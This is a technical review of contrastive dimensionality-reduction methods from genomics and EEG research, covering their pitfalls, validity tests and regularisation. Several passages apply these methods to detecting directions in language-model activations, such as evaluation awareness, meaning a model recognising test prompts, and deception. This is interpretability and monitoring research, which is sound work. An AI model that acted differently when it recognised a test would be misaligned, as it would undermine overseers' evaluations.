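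The average activity of LYZ2 had not shifted, so a difference of means would have missed its part in the change. This shows what comparing covariances can add, although it is one pair of genes picked from 24 experiments with 500 genes each.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the foreground needs its own directions by comparing how well the model fits with and without them. The scores from this comparison were mostly positive even when the researchers assigned cells to foreground and background at random, which left no real difference to find. The scores for the real data were consistently higher. A positive score therefore means little without scores from shuffled data to compare it with.

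### Neural networks

The models described so far are linear. Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, replaced the matrices with neural networks, as did Severson and colleagues. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses each sample into a probability distribution over a few numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the sample from numbers drawn from that distribution. The contrastive version splits these numbers into two groups, z and t, and fixes t at zero when reconstructing a background sample. Information that helps only with foreground samples should then end up in t. *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models*, a review, reports that this approach improved the separation between the leukaemia cells taken before treatment and those taken after. It adds that choosing a background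 is not trivial and affects the results.

ContrastiveVI adapts contrastive dimensionality reduction to gene counts. Weinberger (2025), in *Structured Deep Generative Models for Exploring the Single Cell Landscape*, tested it on idasanutlin, a cancer drug that Jones and colleagues had also studied. The drug blocks a protein that restrains the tumour suppressor p53, so only cells with a working, unmutated p53 gene respond. The data covered 24 cancer cell lines, with treated cells as the foreground and cells given a control compound as the background.

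Ordinary PCA did not clearly separate responding from non-responding cells, and the Poisson model separated them partially. In contrastiveVI, t separated the two groups and correctly mixed the non-responding lines together, since the drug doesn't affect them. The shared numbers, z, separated the cell lines and largely mixed treated with untreated cells. When Weinberger ran the linear model of Severson and colleagues and the Poisson model on the same data, both split some non-responding lines apart in t. A researcher who didn't already know which lines respond could have mistaken those splits for drug effects.

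Weinberger also applied contrastiveVI to gut cells from infected mice. In mice infected with a parasitic worm, genes linked to inflammation became much more active in most cells but little or no more active in tuft cells, a rare type. The original study had not discussed this difference. The plots that support it use gene activity levels that contrastiveVI had smoothed, so they are not an independent check.

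### Results that change with the settings

Hawke and colleagues complain that papers introducing contrastive methods typically show the new method outperforming others under certain settings but rarely explain why those settings were chosen. Their own review compares several methods on the mouse data, and one of them also helped develop both the Poisson model and probabilistic contrastive PCA. Weinberger developed contrastiveVI and chose performance measures that give higher scores to results that match what biologists already knew. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than an independent benchmark.

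Gorla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic subtyping via contrastive learning*, studied how contrastive PCA performs when the right γ is unknown, as in a search for undiscovered subtypes of a disease. They argue that researchers are likely to choose a wrong value and mistake an arbitrary pattern for a subtype. Cross-validation generally doesn't help, because confounds such as ancestry recur in every sample from the same population, so a direction that tracks a confound looks as stable in new data as one that tracks a real subtype. In language model experiments, topic and format would likewise recur in held-out prompts.

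Gorla and colleagues first tested the methods on data with no subtypes. They randomly divided healthy people into "cases" and "controls", then checked how often each method reported subtypes among the cases. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, but on one of the datasets the rate was about 13% for ordinary PCA and about 7% for contrastive PCA with infinite γ. When they had contrastive PCA select a single γ automatically, it always selected no contrast, which is ordinary PCA.

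Their own method, PACA, had a rate below 5%. It works in three steps:

1. Find patterns across the measurements that occur in both datasets, using canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding the combinations of two datasets that agree most closely.
2. Remove the strongest of these shared patterns from the foreground.
3. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

The real datasets seemed to have a few hundred shared patterns, and removing them all would weaken the signal. PACA therefore searches for the smallest number of shared patterns whose removal reveals a pattern specific to the foreground.

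In simulations with two subtypes and 400 shared directions, Gorla and colleagues ran contrastive PCA with ten values of γ and kept the result that best matched the true subtypes, which gave it an unrealistic advantage. PACA still did better unless the subtype signal was very strong. They also tried to recover population differences from chemical marks on the DNA of 481 people of Mexican and Puerto Rican descent, with 651 Europeans as the background. PACA recovered these differences best, and contrastive PCA failed at every γ they tried.

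PACA worked in its developers' tests, but it still requires tuning a cutoff for how much more a direction must vary in the foreground than in the background. Gorla and colleagues normally set this cutoff at 10. The standard version of PACA also needs at least as many measurements as samples in each dataset. A few hundred activations with 4,096 entries each would easily meet this condition.

### Leakage between the two parts

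A model with a shared part, z, and a specific part, t, can put information in the wrong one. If specific signal ends up in z, the researcher may miss it. If shared variation ends up in t, the researcher may report a difference that does not exist, as with the non-responding cell lines.

Weinberger traces one cause to how researchers trained the earlier models. In theory, t is zero for every background sample. In practice, the training objective left out the term that would enforce this, because that term is mathematically undefined when t must be exactly zero. The encoder was therefore free to give background samples non-zero values of t. ContrastiveVI replaces the missing term with a penalty for each background cell:

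‖mean of t‖² + ‖standard deviation of t‖²

The penalty is zero only when the encoder assigns all its probability to t = 0. In *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (2022), Weinberger and two colleagues propose a different constraint for the same purpose, based on a kernel measure of statistical independence.

ContrastiveVI did better than the linear models on the idasanutlin data, but it differs from them in its networks and noise model as well as the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

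*Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (2024) measured leakage directly on simulated data, where the true values of z and t were known. When the model had the correct number of shared and specific variables, very little leaked between them. In another test, much of the background variation leaked into the specific variables. The favourable result is hard to rely on because researchers rarely know the correct numbers in advance.

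No penalty can help if the background data also contains the signal. According to the scvi-tools documentation, *contrastiveVI* may not isolate variation of interest that is also present in the background. The same problem would arise in a search for an evaluation-awareness direction if the language model recognised some of the supposedly ordinary background prompts as tests.

### Directions that are hard to tie to genes

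Each direction that contrastive PCA finds is a weighted mixture of every gene in the data. Hawke and colleagues point out that a researcher can plot the weights, but that the plot gives no principled way to tell which genes or biological pathways matter most. Neural networks don't solve this problem, because individual dimensions of t may have no separate interpretation, according to the scvi-tools documentation.

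One fix is to add a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. Severson and colleagues tried this on 23 measurements from body sensors, with people cycling or squatting as the foreground and the same people lying still as the background. The model separated the two activities while giving no weight to the six magnetometer readings, so a researcher could drop those sensors. However, Severson and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by inspecting the results, which has the same problem as choosing γ by eye.

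Other methods select individual measurements. Contrastive CUR scores each measurement by dividing its weight in the foreground's main directions by its weight in the background's. Hawke and colleagues applied contrastive CUR and a method that selects with neural networks to the mouse data. Both picked proteins whose levels differed between the foreground and the background, and between shocked mice with and without Down syndrome.

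Jones and colleagues instead tested whole sets of genes that biologists had already linked to a pathway. For idasanutlin, the p53 pathway ranked second among all the sets. That result is convincing because biologists already knew that the drug acts through this pathway.

A direction can be hard to interpret even when its highest-weighted genes are known. In artery samples from people with and without heart disease, the genes with the largest weights in one direction encode surfactant proteins. Jones and colleagues connect these proteins to oxygen delivery, which heart disease disrupts. But surfactant proteins come mainly from the lungs, so stray lung material in some samples is another possible explanation.

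These fixes would help less with language models, because the entries of an activation have no names, so a short list of the important ones would reveal little. A researcher would instead have to examine which prompts score high and low along the direction.

### When batch and condition coincide

Laboratories process samples in batches, and samples from different batches often differ for technical reasons. Researchers try to remove these differences, but if most samples from patients with one condition were in the same batch, the correction can also remove real biological differences.

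When a researcher removes a direction from the data, the direction of interest loses a fraction c² of its variance, where c is the cosine between the two. The loss is 9% at a cosine of 0.3 and 81% at 0.9. Gorla and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations, where every method lost much of its power when the subtypes correlated strongly with variation that cases and controls shared.

They also tested a mild case on real data. They combined 472 people with schizophrenia and 172 with bipolar disorder into one foreground, as if these were two subtypes of one illness, and used 644 people with neither as the background. The laboratories had prepared the RNA in two ways, and the preparation method was slightly correlated with diagnosis, at 0.12.

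The first ordinary principal component correlated with diagnosis (−0.26), but it correlated more strongly with the preparation method (0.70), and the first two components together separated the two methods perfectly. Gorla and colleagues therefore looked for signal that these two components could not explain. Contrastive PCA found no clear signal, even with the best γ chosen in hindsight (p = 0.056). PACA found a clear signal (p = 0.00000026), and a separate analysis of the participants' DNA found genetic differences along the direction PACA had identified.

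This repair worked because the overlap was small. If a site contributed only cases, its technical quirks would appear only in the foreground, and a contrastive method could mistake them for a subtype. Gorla and colleagues advise considering whether to exclude such sites before running PACA. Recording each sample's batch would not help if batch and condition coincided completely, because nothing in the data could separate their effects. A researcher who took every test prompt from one benchmark and every ordinary prompt from chat logs would have the same problem.

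## What did neuroscience learn about separating conditions in recordings?

Neuroscientists used a variance-ratio method called common spatial patterns long before contrastive PCA appeared. It compares electrical recordings of the brain under two conditions. Researchers rely on it to build brain–computer interfaces, which let people control a machine through brain activity alone. When the interface controls a cursor, a bad direction is soon noticed because the cursor moves the wrong way.

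### Common spatial patterns

An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages at dozens of electrodes on the scalp. At rest, the brain areas that control the hands produce a rhythm of about 8 to 14 cycles per second. When a person imagines moving one hand, this rhythm weakens over the opposite side of the brain. A computer can therefore work out which hand the person imagined moving by detecting which side has the weaker rhythm.

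However, each electrode picks up a mixture of signals, including a stronger rhythm from the visual areas at nearly the same frequency. Suppose electrode 1 picks up both the hand rhythm and the visual rhythm, while electrode 2 picks up only the visual rhythm. The visual rhythm has variance 100 in both conditions, and the hand rhythm has variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Electrode 1 then has variance 104 in the first condition and 101 in the second, a difference of only about 3%. Subtracting electrode 2 from electrode 1 cancels the visual rhythm and leaves the hand rhythm, which has four times as much variance in the first condition as in the second.

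Common spatial patterns finds such weightings automatically. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure used in Berlin, where people wearing 55 electrodes imagined moving the left hand, the right hand or the right foot, 140 times each.

1. Keep only a band of frequencies, often 7 to 30 cycles per second.
2. Compute one covariance matrix across the electrodes for each of two imagined movements.
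3. Solve the generalised eigenvalue problem of the variance-ratio method. Each solution is a list of 55 weights, one per electrode.
4. Keep about six solutions, three with the highest ratios and three with the lowest.
5. For each trial, compute the logarithm of the variance along each solution, and pass these six numbers to a Fisher discriminant, a classifier that multiplies the difference between the group means by the inverse of the within-group covariance.

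Blankertz and colleagues also write the objective as the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, the formula de Oliveira and colleagues published 17 years later as generalised contrastive PCA. Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025) show in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I* that ordinary contrastive PCA approximates a ratio of the same form.

EEG suits a covariance contrast unusually well. A rhythm swings above and below zero, and the filtering in step 1 removes any constant offset, so the mean is zero in both conditions and a difference of means can't separate them. Each trial also contains many time points, so it has its own variance that the classifier can use. A language model's activation at the last token of a prompt is a single point, which has a position along a direction but no variance. Success on EEG is therefore weak evidence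 that refusal or deception would appear as a change in variance.

### Accuracy on new data

*Optimal spatial filtering of single trial EEG during imagined hand movement* (Ramoser, Muller-Gerking and Pfurtscheller, 2000), a standard early study, used the method to distinguish imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand ones. The best classification accuracies for its three subjects were 90.8%, 92.7% and 99.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

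Blankertz and colleagues report two studies in which people steered a cursor to one of two targets by imagining movements, so every test used new data. In the first, five people hit the correct target 90.5% of the time on average. In the second, 13 people who had never used such a system averaged 82.6%, with individual results ranging from 54% to 93%. Each average excludes one further person for whom the researchers could not train a reasonable classifier. For each person, the researchers picked the two imagined movements that were easiest to tell apart.

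The method's main settings are the frequency band and the time window. Blankertz and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them on 13 datasets.

| Choice of settings | Error on second half of calibration data | Error in later cursor session |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| Automatic, per person | 8.4% | 20.0% |
| By hand, per person | 4.3% | 17.9% |

The last column scores one-second stretches of cursor movement, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The relevant comparison is between the automatic and manual rows. In the first test, the experimenter had seen all the calibration data, including the half used for testing, while the automatic procedure used only the other half. The manual settings scored 4.1 percentage points higher. On the later session, which was not used to choose either set of settings, they scored 2.1 points higher, or only 0.6 if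 one dataset is left out. The gap may have narrowed partly because the automatic procedure had twice as much data the second time. But choosing the manual settings after seeing the test data probably accounts for part of their original advantage.

### Too many electrodes and too few trials

*Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs* (Lotte and Guan, 2011) compared standard common spatial patterns with ten regularised versions, which add prior assumptions to make up for scarce or noisy data. The comparison used public competition data from 17 people, some of whom had 118 electrodes and as few as 28 training trials. With 118 electrodes, a covariance matrix has 7,021 separate entries to estimate.

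Some versions pull each covariance matrix towards a simpler one, such as the identity matrix or an average from other people. Others add a penalty to the ratio itself:

wᵀC₁w / (wᵀC₂w + α‖w‖²)

Here w is the list of electrode weights, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices for the two movements, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the same fix as adding a constant to every background variance, which dealt with the nearly silent axis in the earlier worked example.

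The best versions raised mean accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points and median accuracy by almost 10. The gains were mainly among people for whom the standard method had worked badly. In follow-up statistical tests, only the simple penalty above was significantly better than the standard method, although a refinement had slightly higher average accuracy. The refinement penalised electrodes more heavily if they had carried little weight in other people's solutions. Two of the ten versions did not beat the standard method.

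Lotte and Guan chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation on the training trials. Surprisingly, the regularised versions did worse than the standard one for a few people, even though cross-validation could have set the penalty to practically zero. Lotte and Guan suspect that the signals had changed between training and testing, which would make performance on the training data a poor guide to performance on the test data.

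A single bad trial can also produce a direction. In one person's data, Blankertz and colleagues traced the top-ranked direction mainly to one trial in which one electrode had an extremely high variance. The median variance per trial along that direction was the same for both movements, and they suggest ranking directions by these medians instead of by pooled variances. The classifier usually gives such a direction almost no weight, so accuracy suffers little, but a researcher who interprets the top direction without a classifier lacks this safeguard.

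Software for common spatial patterns can fail without warning when the data vary in fewer dimensions than there are electrodes. This often happens in EEG because researchers first remove blinks and muscle activity, and each component removed takes away a dimension. Rybář, Daly and Poli, in *Potential pitfalls of widely used implementations of common spatial patterns*, removed between 23 and 63 of 118 components from each of five people's recordings, then ran several implementations. Those that ignored the missing dimensions lost up to 32 percentage points of mean accuracy. Some returned complex numbers as weights, and the classifier accepted them, which hid the problem. Using PCA to reduce the data to its remaining dimensions fixed the problem.

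### Drift between sessions

EEG signals change as people tire, electrodes shift and attention wanders. They change enough from day to day that researchers usually repeat a 15- to 35-minute calibration session before each day's experiments.

One response is to measure the disturbance and include it in the background. Blankertz, Kawanabe and colleagues, in *Invariant Common Spatial Patterns*, recorded people with their eyes open for about 40 seconds and closed for about 20, which changes the strength of the visual rhythm. They then replaced the denominator of the ratio with

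(1 − ξ)(Σ₁ + Σ₂) + ξΞ

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances for the two movements, Ξ is the covariance of the disturbance, and ξ sets the balance between them. To test the result, they took the visual rhythm from a separate recording and added increasing amounts of it to the test data.

| Visual rhythm added | Error, standard method | Error, invariant method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 9.3% |
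| 0.5 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 11.4% |

The standard method held up under moderate disturbance but failed badly when the disturbance was stronger. The invariant method's performance barely changed, but the test was favourable because the added disturbance was the kind the method was built to ignore. *Stationary Common Spatial Patterns for non-stationary EEG data* describes a method that instead favours directions along which the signal stays stable over the recording.

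Adjusting only the classifier's threshold is simpler and often works. In their 2008 review, Blankertz and colleagues describe earlier findings that this compensates for drift "astonishingly well". Recomputing the electrode weights as well helped only slightly and sometimes increased the error. In those experiments, the directions had mostly remained useful, but the best threshold between the classes had shifted.

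### Replay in the rat hippocampus

Researchers usually judge common spatial patterns by how well it sorts labelled trials. De Oliveira and colleagues tried something closer to discovery when they reanalysed recordings from rats that ran back and forth along a track, with a puff of air at one spot when they ran in one direction. Neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in patterns that reflect the animal's location. The neurons often repeat these patterns after the task, which is called replay. Neuroscientists usually detect replay by recording the patterns during the task and searching for them afterwards.

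De Oliveira and colleagues ran generalised contrastive PCA with activity from after the task as the foreground and activity from before it as the background. They used no task recordings to find the directions, then projected the activity from the task runs onto the top two. The start, the air puff and the end of the track occupied separate regions of the plot, with bundles of paths between them. PCA on the task recordings themselves gave a similar plot, but PCA on the recordings from before or after the task showed no such structure.

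They judged the resemblance by eye. Since these neurons encode location, many projections might show some trace of the track, so the main evidence that this one is special is the failure of ordinary PCA. Another weakness is that all the foreground data came after all the background data, so any slow change in the electrodes or in the rats' alertness would look specific to the foreground. But such a change probably wouldn't produce a map of the track, so replay is the more likely explanation.

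Contrastive PCA revealed the track only under some settings. When de Oliveira and colleagues used the automatic procedure to compare all 48 dimensions, it proposed γ values of 0.4 and 942.7, and neither revealed the track. When they compared only two dimensions, one of the proposed values, 1.4, revealed it. The number of dimensions therefore needs tuning as well as γ.

De Oliveira and colleagues attribute contrastive PCA's bias towards high-variance directions to sampling error. Raising γ counters the bias, but values above 1 give strongly negative scores to high-variance directions that both datasets share. Researchers generally take a negative score to mean that the background varies more, which would have been wrong for most of those directions in the simulations. One γ also can't easily suit two patterns of very different size, so only a narrow range of values worked in the second simulation,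 where one of the foreground's patterns lay in a high-variance dimension and the other in a low-variance one.

### Autism and brain anatomy

In 2022, Aidas Aglinskas and colleagues applied the contrastive variational autoencoder described earlier to brain scans from the public ABIDE I collection. The foreground was scans of 512 autistic people, and the background was scans of 470 typically developing people. The network separated features of brain anatomy that both groups share from features that vary only among the autistic participants.

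*Precision psychiatry requires disentangling disorder‐specific variation*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that the autism-specific features correlated with symptom severity, including scores on the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard clinical assessment. Features from an autoencoder without a background dataset showed little or no relationship with symptoms. The correlation with symptoms is better evidence than a plot with clear clusters, because symptom scores are measured independently of the scans.

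The usual alternative is to match each autistic participant with a typical one of similar age, sex and IQ, scanned at the same site. *Disentangling disorder-specific variation is key for precision psychiatry in autism* argues that matching works only if the shared sources of variation are few and known, whereas brain anatomy depends on many genetic and environmental factors, some unknown. A background group can capture unknown factors as long as they vary in both groups. But if autistic participants moved more in the scanner, for example, the resulting blur could end up among the autism-specific features and might even correlate with symptoms.

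Aglinskas, Bergeron and Anzellotti (2025) later tested the method, but not the finding about autism, in *Understanding heterogeneity in psychiatric disorders*. They used synthetic brain scans for which they knew the correct answer, and examined how the results depend on network size and the amount of training data. They also introduced a training procedure to make the results more reproducible. They write that, before their study, it was unknown whether such networks could identify subtypes of a disorder or separate two disorders in the same person.

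### Several labelled variables at once

Many experiments vary more than one thing. An animal might see one of several stimuli and then make one of two choices, and a single neuron often responds to both. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes demixed PCA, which uses labels for all these variables to look for separate directions for each.

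The method first averages the activity over trials of the same type. To isolate the effect of the stimulus, it then averages over the choices as well, leaving a table X_s that depends only on the stimulus. Finally it looks for two small matrices, D and F, that minimise

‖X_s − F D X‖²

where X is the averaged activity with all the variables still mixed together. D reads the stimulus out of the mixture, and F reconstructs the activity that the stimulus produces. The method repeats this for the choice and for any other variable. *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* describes the result as a compromise: PCA preserves the shape of the data but mixes the variables, while a linear discriminant separates the variables but distorts the shape.

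Demixed PCA doesn't need a background dataset, because it separates each variable from the others by averaging. But it requires a label for every variable of interest, and it can't discover unlabelled subgroups, which contrastive PCA can do. Averaging also discards most of the variation within a condition, which contrastive PCA depends on. With a single variable that has two values, only the difference between the two means remains after averaging. Demixed PCA is therefore closer to a difference of means, extended to several variables, than to a covariance contrast.

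Separating conditions in neural recordings raises some of the same practical problems as the contrastive methods. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, a study of animals running through a maze, added a small regularisation constant to limit noise from low-variance dimensions. The resulting directions also overlapped, so the study made them perpendicular in a separate step.

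### Sample size, drift and design for activations

Some form of regularisation is hard to avoid in activation experiments, which typically have far less data per estimated value than the EEG studies that needed it. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries for 4,096-dimensional activations, compared with 7,021 for 118 electrodes. Each prompt also supplies only one data point, while each EEG trial supplies many samples over time. Recording every token of a response would supply more points, but neighbouring tokens share much of their content, so a thousand tokens from ten responses would provide much less information than a thousand separate prompts.

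Fatigue does not affect a language model with fixed weights, but the prompts it receives can change between the experiment and later use. To prepare for this, researchers could adapt the invariant method by writing the same requests in many formats, measuring the covariance due to format alone, and adding it to the background. The EEG results on thresholds also suggest checking more than AUROC. If a new set of prompts raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold would start raising false alarms.

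Good experimental design can remove some confounds before any analysis. In the maze study, the animals had one set of goals in the first and third blocks of trials and another set in the second. The researchers pooled the first and third blocks and compared them with the second. If the blocks are about equally long, a steady drift affects both sides of this comparison equally, which it would not do in a before-and-after comparison. The equivalent for prompts is to include both conditions from every source and in every format.

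Suppose the average score along a direction is 1 for ordinary requests in a chat format, 3 for ordinary requests in an exam format, 5 for tests in a chat format and 7 for tests in an exam format. Averaging over formats shows that being a test adds 4 to the score, and averaging over tests and ordinary requests shows that the exam format adds 2. A researcher who had collected only ordinary chats and exam-style tests would see only the combined difference of 6, as happens when batch and condition coincide.

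## How can one tell whether a contrast has found anything real?

A contrastive method returns a top direction for any two datasets, even two random halves of the same one. In their review, Hawke and colleagues recommend checking, before any contrastive analysis, whether the background is suitable and whether the foreground has structure that the background lacks. With activations, one should also check whether there are enough prompts to estimate a covariance matrix.

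### Is the background valid?

Park, Sun and colleagues, in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025), note that researchers had no established criterion for choosing a background, and propose a statistical test called BasCoD. Its linear version resembles the model of Severson and colleagues, except that every dataset, including a candidate background, may have directions of its own:

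x = Sz + Wt + noise

The directions S are shared by all datasets, while W differs between them. A background is valid if it has no Wt term. The directions in which it varies then span a space that lies inside the foreground's.

Suppose the foreground is test-like prompts about cooking and programming. Ordinary requests on the same topics would make a valid background. If half of those requests were in French, the background would vary by language but the foreground would not. This is harmless if the language direction is perpendicular to the direction for the behaviour of interest, because contrastive PCA gives the language direction a negative score. But if the cosine between the two is 0.5, a quarter of the language variance lies along the behaviour direction. With a language variance of 40 and γ = 1, the method would subtract an extra 10 from the behaviour direction's score, which could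 easily cause it to miss that direction.

Hawke and colleagues describe the test as follows:

1. Estimate the main directions of the foreground and of the candidate background.
2. Project each background direction g onto the foreground's space, which gives P₀g. Under the null hypothesis that the background is valid, the projection changes nothing, so g = P₀g.
3. Compute the correlation r between the entries of g and those of P₀g.
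4. Apply the Fisher transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the random error roughly the same size whatever the value of r.
5. Combine the evidence from all the directions with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over their p-values and compares the total with a chi-square distribution.

If three background directions had p-values of 0.04, 0.30 and 0.50, the total would be 10.2 and the combined p-value about 0.12. The researcher would keep this background, although one direction looks suspicious by itself. A small combined p-value would be a reason to drop the background. For contrastive neural networks, which have no fixed directions, BasCoD first fits a linear approximation to the network's output.

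Park and colleagues report that BasCoD found suitable backgrounds across diverse single-cell datasets, and that these backgrounds improved the contrast and made the results easier to interpret. A sharper contrast can still separate the data by the wrong feature, as when the faces separated most cleanly by skin colour.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a background is suitable. A large p-value may only mean that there were too few samples to reveal a problem. And because the test checks only whether the background's space fits inside the foreground's, an exact copy of the foreground would pass. BasCoD therefore can't detect when a background contains the behaviour of interest, such as when ordinary prompts trigger evaluation awareness. It also can't detect when a background varies too little. A background made up only of cooking requests would pass, but it wouldn't help remove the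 difference between cooking and programming.

### Does the foreground have directions of its own?

The next check reverses the comparison and tests whether the foreground's space lies inside the background's. If it does, the foreground has no new directions. In an earlier paper, *Contrastive dimension reduction: when and how?* (2024), Hawke and colleagues introduced a test for this and a way to count the new directions.

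Both rely on principal angles, which measure how two spaces are tilted relative to each other. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees. Their second is 90 degrees because the wall rises at a right angle to the floor.

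To calculate the angles, a researcher takes the top d_x principal components of the foreground and the top d_y of the background as the columns of two matrices, U_x and U_y. The singular values of U_xᵀU_y are the cosines of the principal angles. A cosine of 1 means that the spaces share a direction. Estimated cosines fall slightly below 1 even for shared directions, so Hawke and colleagues use a threshold:

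contrastive dimension = number of cosines below 0.9 + max(d_x − d_y, 0)

A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. The last term covers the case where the foreground has more dimensions than the background, since the extra dimensions must be new.

The count carries no measure of uncertainty, so a separate bootstrap test estimates how small the smallest cosine could be by chance. If the foreground has no directions of its own, adding foreground samples to the background introduces nothing new. The test imitates that situation:

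1. Draw a new foreground from the real one, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new background from the real foreground and background pooled together.
3. Compute the smallest cosine between the two new spaces.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the smallest cosine is lower than in the real data.

In simulations with six foreground-specific directions, the estimator counted six in all 100 trials, and the test's average p-value was 0.029. In simulations with none, the average p-value was 0.81. A perfectly calibrated test would average 0.5, so this one is conservative. It rarely gives false positives but is more likely to miss real structure. The estimator overcounted in the simulations with none, finding 0.44 specific directions on average. The smallest cosine in those simulations averaged 0.901, almost exactly at the threshold, and Hawke and colleagues suggest that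 a lower threshold may be wise.

They also analysed ten real datasets. In four of them, including the mouse proteins, the estimated dimension was higher for the foreground than for the background, so the test did not apply. These are the results for the other six:

| Foreground | p-value | Estimated specific directions |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on grass | 0.008 | 5 |
| Body sensors during exercise | below 0.001 | 1 |
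| Leukaemia cells | 0.073 | 17 |
| Infected gut cells | 0.161 | 10 |
| Faces with glasses | 0.138 | 1 |
| Faces with hats | 0.063 | 2 |

Only two of the six p-values are below 0.05. For the leukaemia cells, the estimator gives 17 specific directions, but the test cannot rule out zero. Hawke and colleagues suggest that the test may be too conservative, or that a linear method may miss the difference because some of the data has curved patterns. Both a non-significant result and a dimension count on its own are therefore weak evidence about whether a contrast has found anything real.

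The count also depends heavily on the threshold. For the digits, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the estimate from five directions to two. A classifier that used contrastive PCA components to tell zeros from ones was 58% accurate with one component, 94.1% with two and 94.5% with five, so the last three added little.

The researcher must also supply d_x and d_y, which are hard to estimate. Some of the estimators Hawke and colleagues tried gave values as low as zero or as high as the number of measurements. If d_x is too small, the check can miss a low-variance behaviour, just as keeping two principal components did in the earlier worked example.

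Even with the right dimensions, the check detects only directions that are new to the foreground. If a behaviour varies somewhat in the background and much more in the foreground, its direction belongs to both spaces, so the check does not count it, though contrastive PCA might find it.

### Are there enough prompts?

A covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred activations of 4,096 entries each is rank-deficient. With 400 prompts, all the estimated variance lies within the span of at most 399 perpendicular directions, and the matrix gives every direction perpendicular to those a variance of zero, whatever its true variance.

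The nonzero estimated variances are far too large. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, for a total of 4,096. The sample has roughly the same total variance in only 399 directions, an average of about 10 each. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimates will range from about 4.8 to 17.6. PCA would therefore report a top direction with about 17.6 times its true variance, even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

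Dividing one such estimate by another increases the error, because a variance-ratio method searches for directions where the foreground estimate happens to be too high and the background estimate too low. The table shows the theory's predictions for 400 foreground and 400 background prompts with Gaussian variation. The middle column gives the highest estimated ratio when both sets come from the same source, so every true ratio is 1. In the last column, one direction has a true ratio of 5.

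| Dimensions | Highest ratio by chance | Estimate for a true ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| 300 | 62 | hidden in the noise |
| 400 or more | no limit | hidden in the noise |

With 50 dimensions, the real direction clearly stands out. With 200, it barely exceeds the chance level, and a researcher who saw a ratio of 14 without knowing that level might think it impressive. (Dividing isn't always unstable in high dimensions. Wu (2025), in *PCA++*, describes a related method that remains stable, but it looks for structure that stays the same across conditions.)

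The principal-angle method has a similar problem. Hawke and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated cosines that grows with √(d/n) + d/n, where d is the number of measurements and n is the number of samples. For 4,096 measurements and 400 prompts, this sum is 13.4 before multiplying by several other factors. Since an estimated cosine between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, the theorem gives no useful guarantee here. All ten of their real datasets had more samples than measurements, so the results above provide little evidence about the typical activation experiment.

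### Shrinkage and reduction

Collecting several times as many prompts as dimensions is the most direct solution. When that is too expensive, shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance C towards one with equal variance in every direction:

C′ = (1 − ρ)C + ρmI

Here m is the average variance and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. In the example where every true variance is 1, ρ = 0.9 raises the zeros to 0.9 and lowers 17.6 to 2.7. This resembles adding a constant to every background variance, but m changes with the scale of the activations, so the same ρ can work at different layers. Standard formulas, such as Ledoit and Wolf's, set ρ to minimise the expected error in the whole matrix, which may not be best for finding a particular behaviour.

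A dominant axis can inflate the average variance, m. In some middle layers of Pythia-160M, one component holds 93% of the variance, which makes m about 14 times the average variance of the remaining directions. Strong shrinkage would then obscure the differences among those directions. Removing the dominant axis first would help, provided that axis doesn't carry the behaviour.

Reducing the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA has a similar purpose, but it can create a false contrast if a researcher chooses the dimensions using only the foreground. The top dimension could then have an estimated variance of 17.6 in the foreground and about 1 in the background, even when both sets come from the same source. Using a third set of prompts only to choose the dimensions avoids this.

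Choosing how many dimensions to keep is harder. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that the true number is unknown for gene data and that different methods keep very different numbers. Because too few dimensions may discard the behaviour and too many bring back the noise, it makes sense to report results for several choices.

RECODE, a genomics method from *Resolution of the curse of dimensionality in single-cell RNA sequencing data analysis*, combines the two repairs. It rescales the noise to variance 1 for every gene, corrects the variances of the main components, and sets the other components to zero. However, it relies on a theory of how sequencers sample molecules, and activations have no such measurement noise. Their error comes from the choice of prompts. A ratio method would also have to stay within the components RECODE keeps to avoid dividing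 by zero.

### Four simple checks

Swapping the foreground and background shows how much variation is specific to the background. With the variance-ratio method, this requires no new calculation, since each ratio becomes its reciprocal. If the highest ratio is 6 before the swap and 5.8 after it, either the background has about as much structure of its own as the foreground, or both numbers are noise. The swap may reveal different groups. Tu and colleagues expect that using negative emotions as the background would preserve the differences among the other emotions, and that swapping the two sets would preserve the differences among the negative ones instead.

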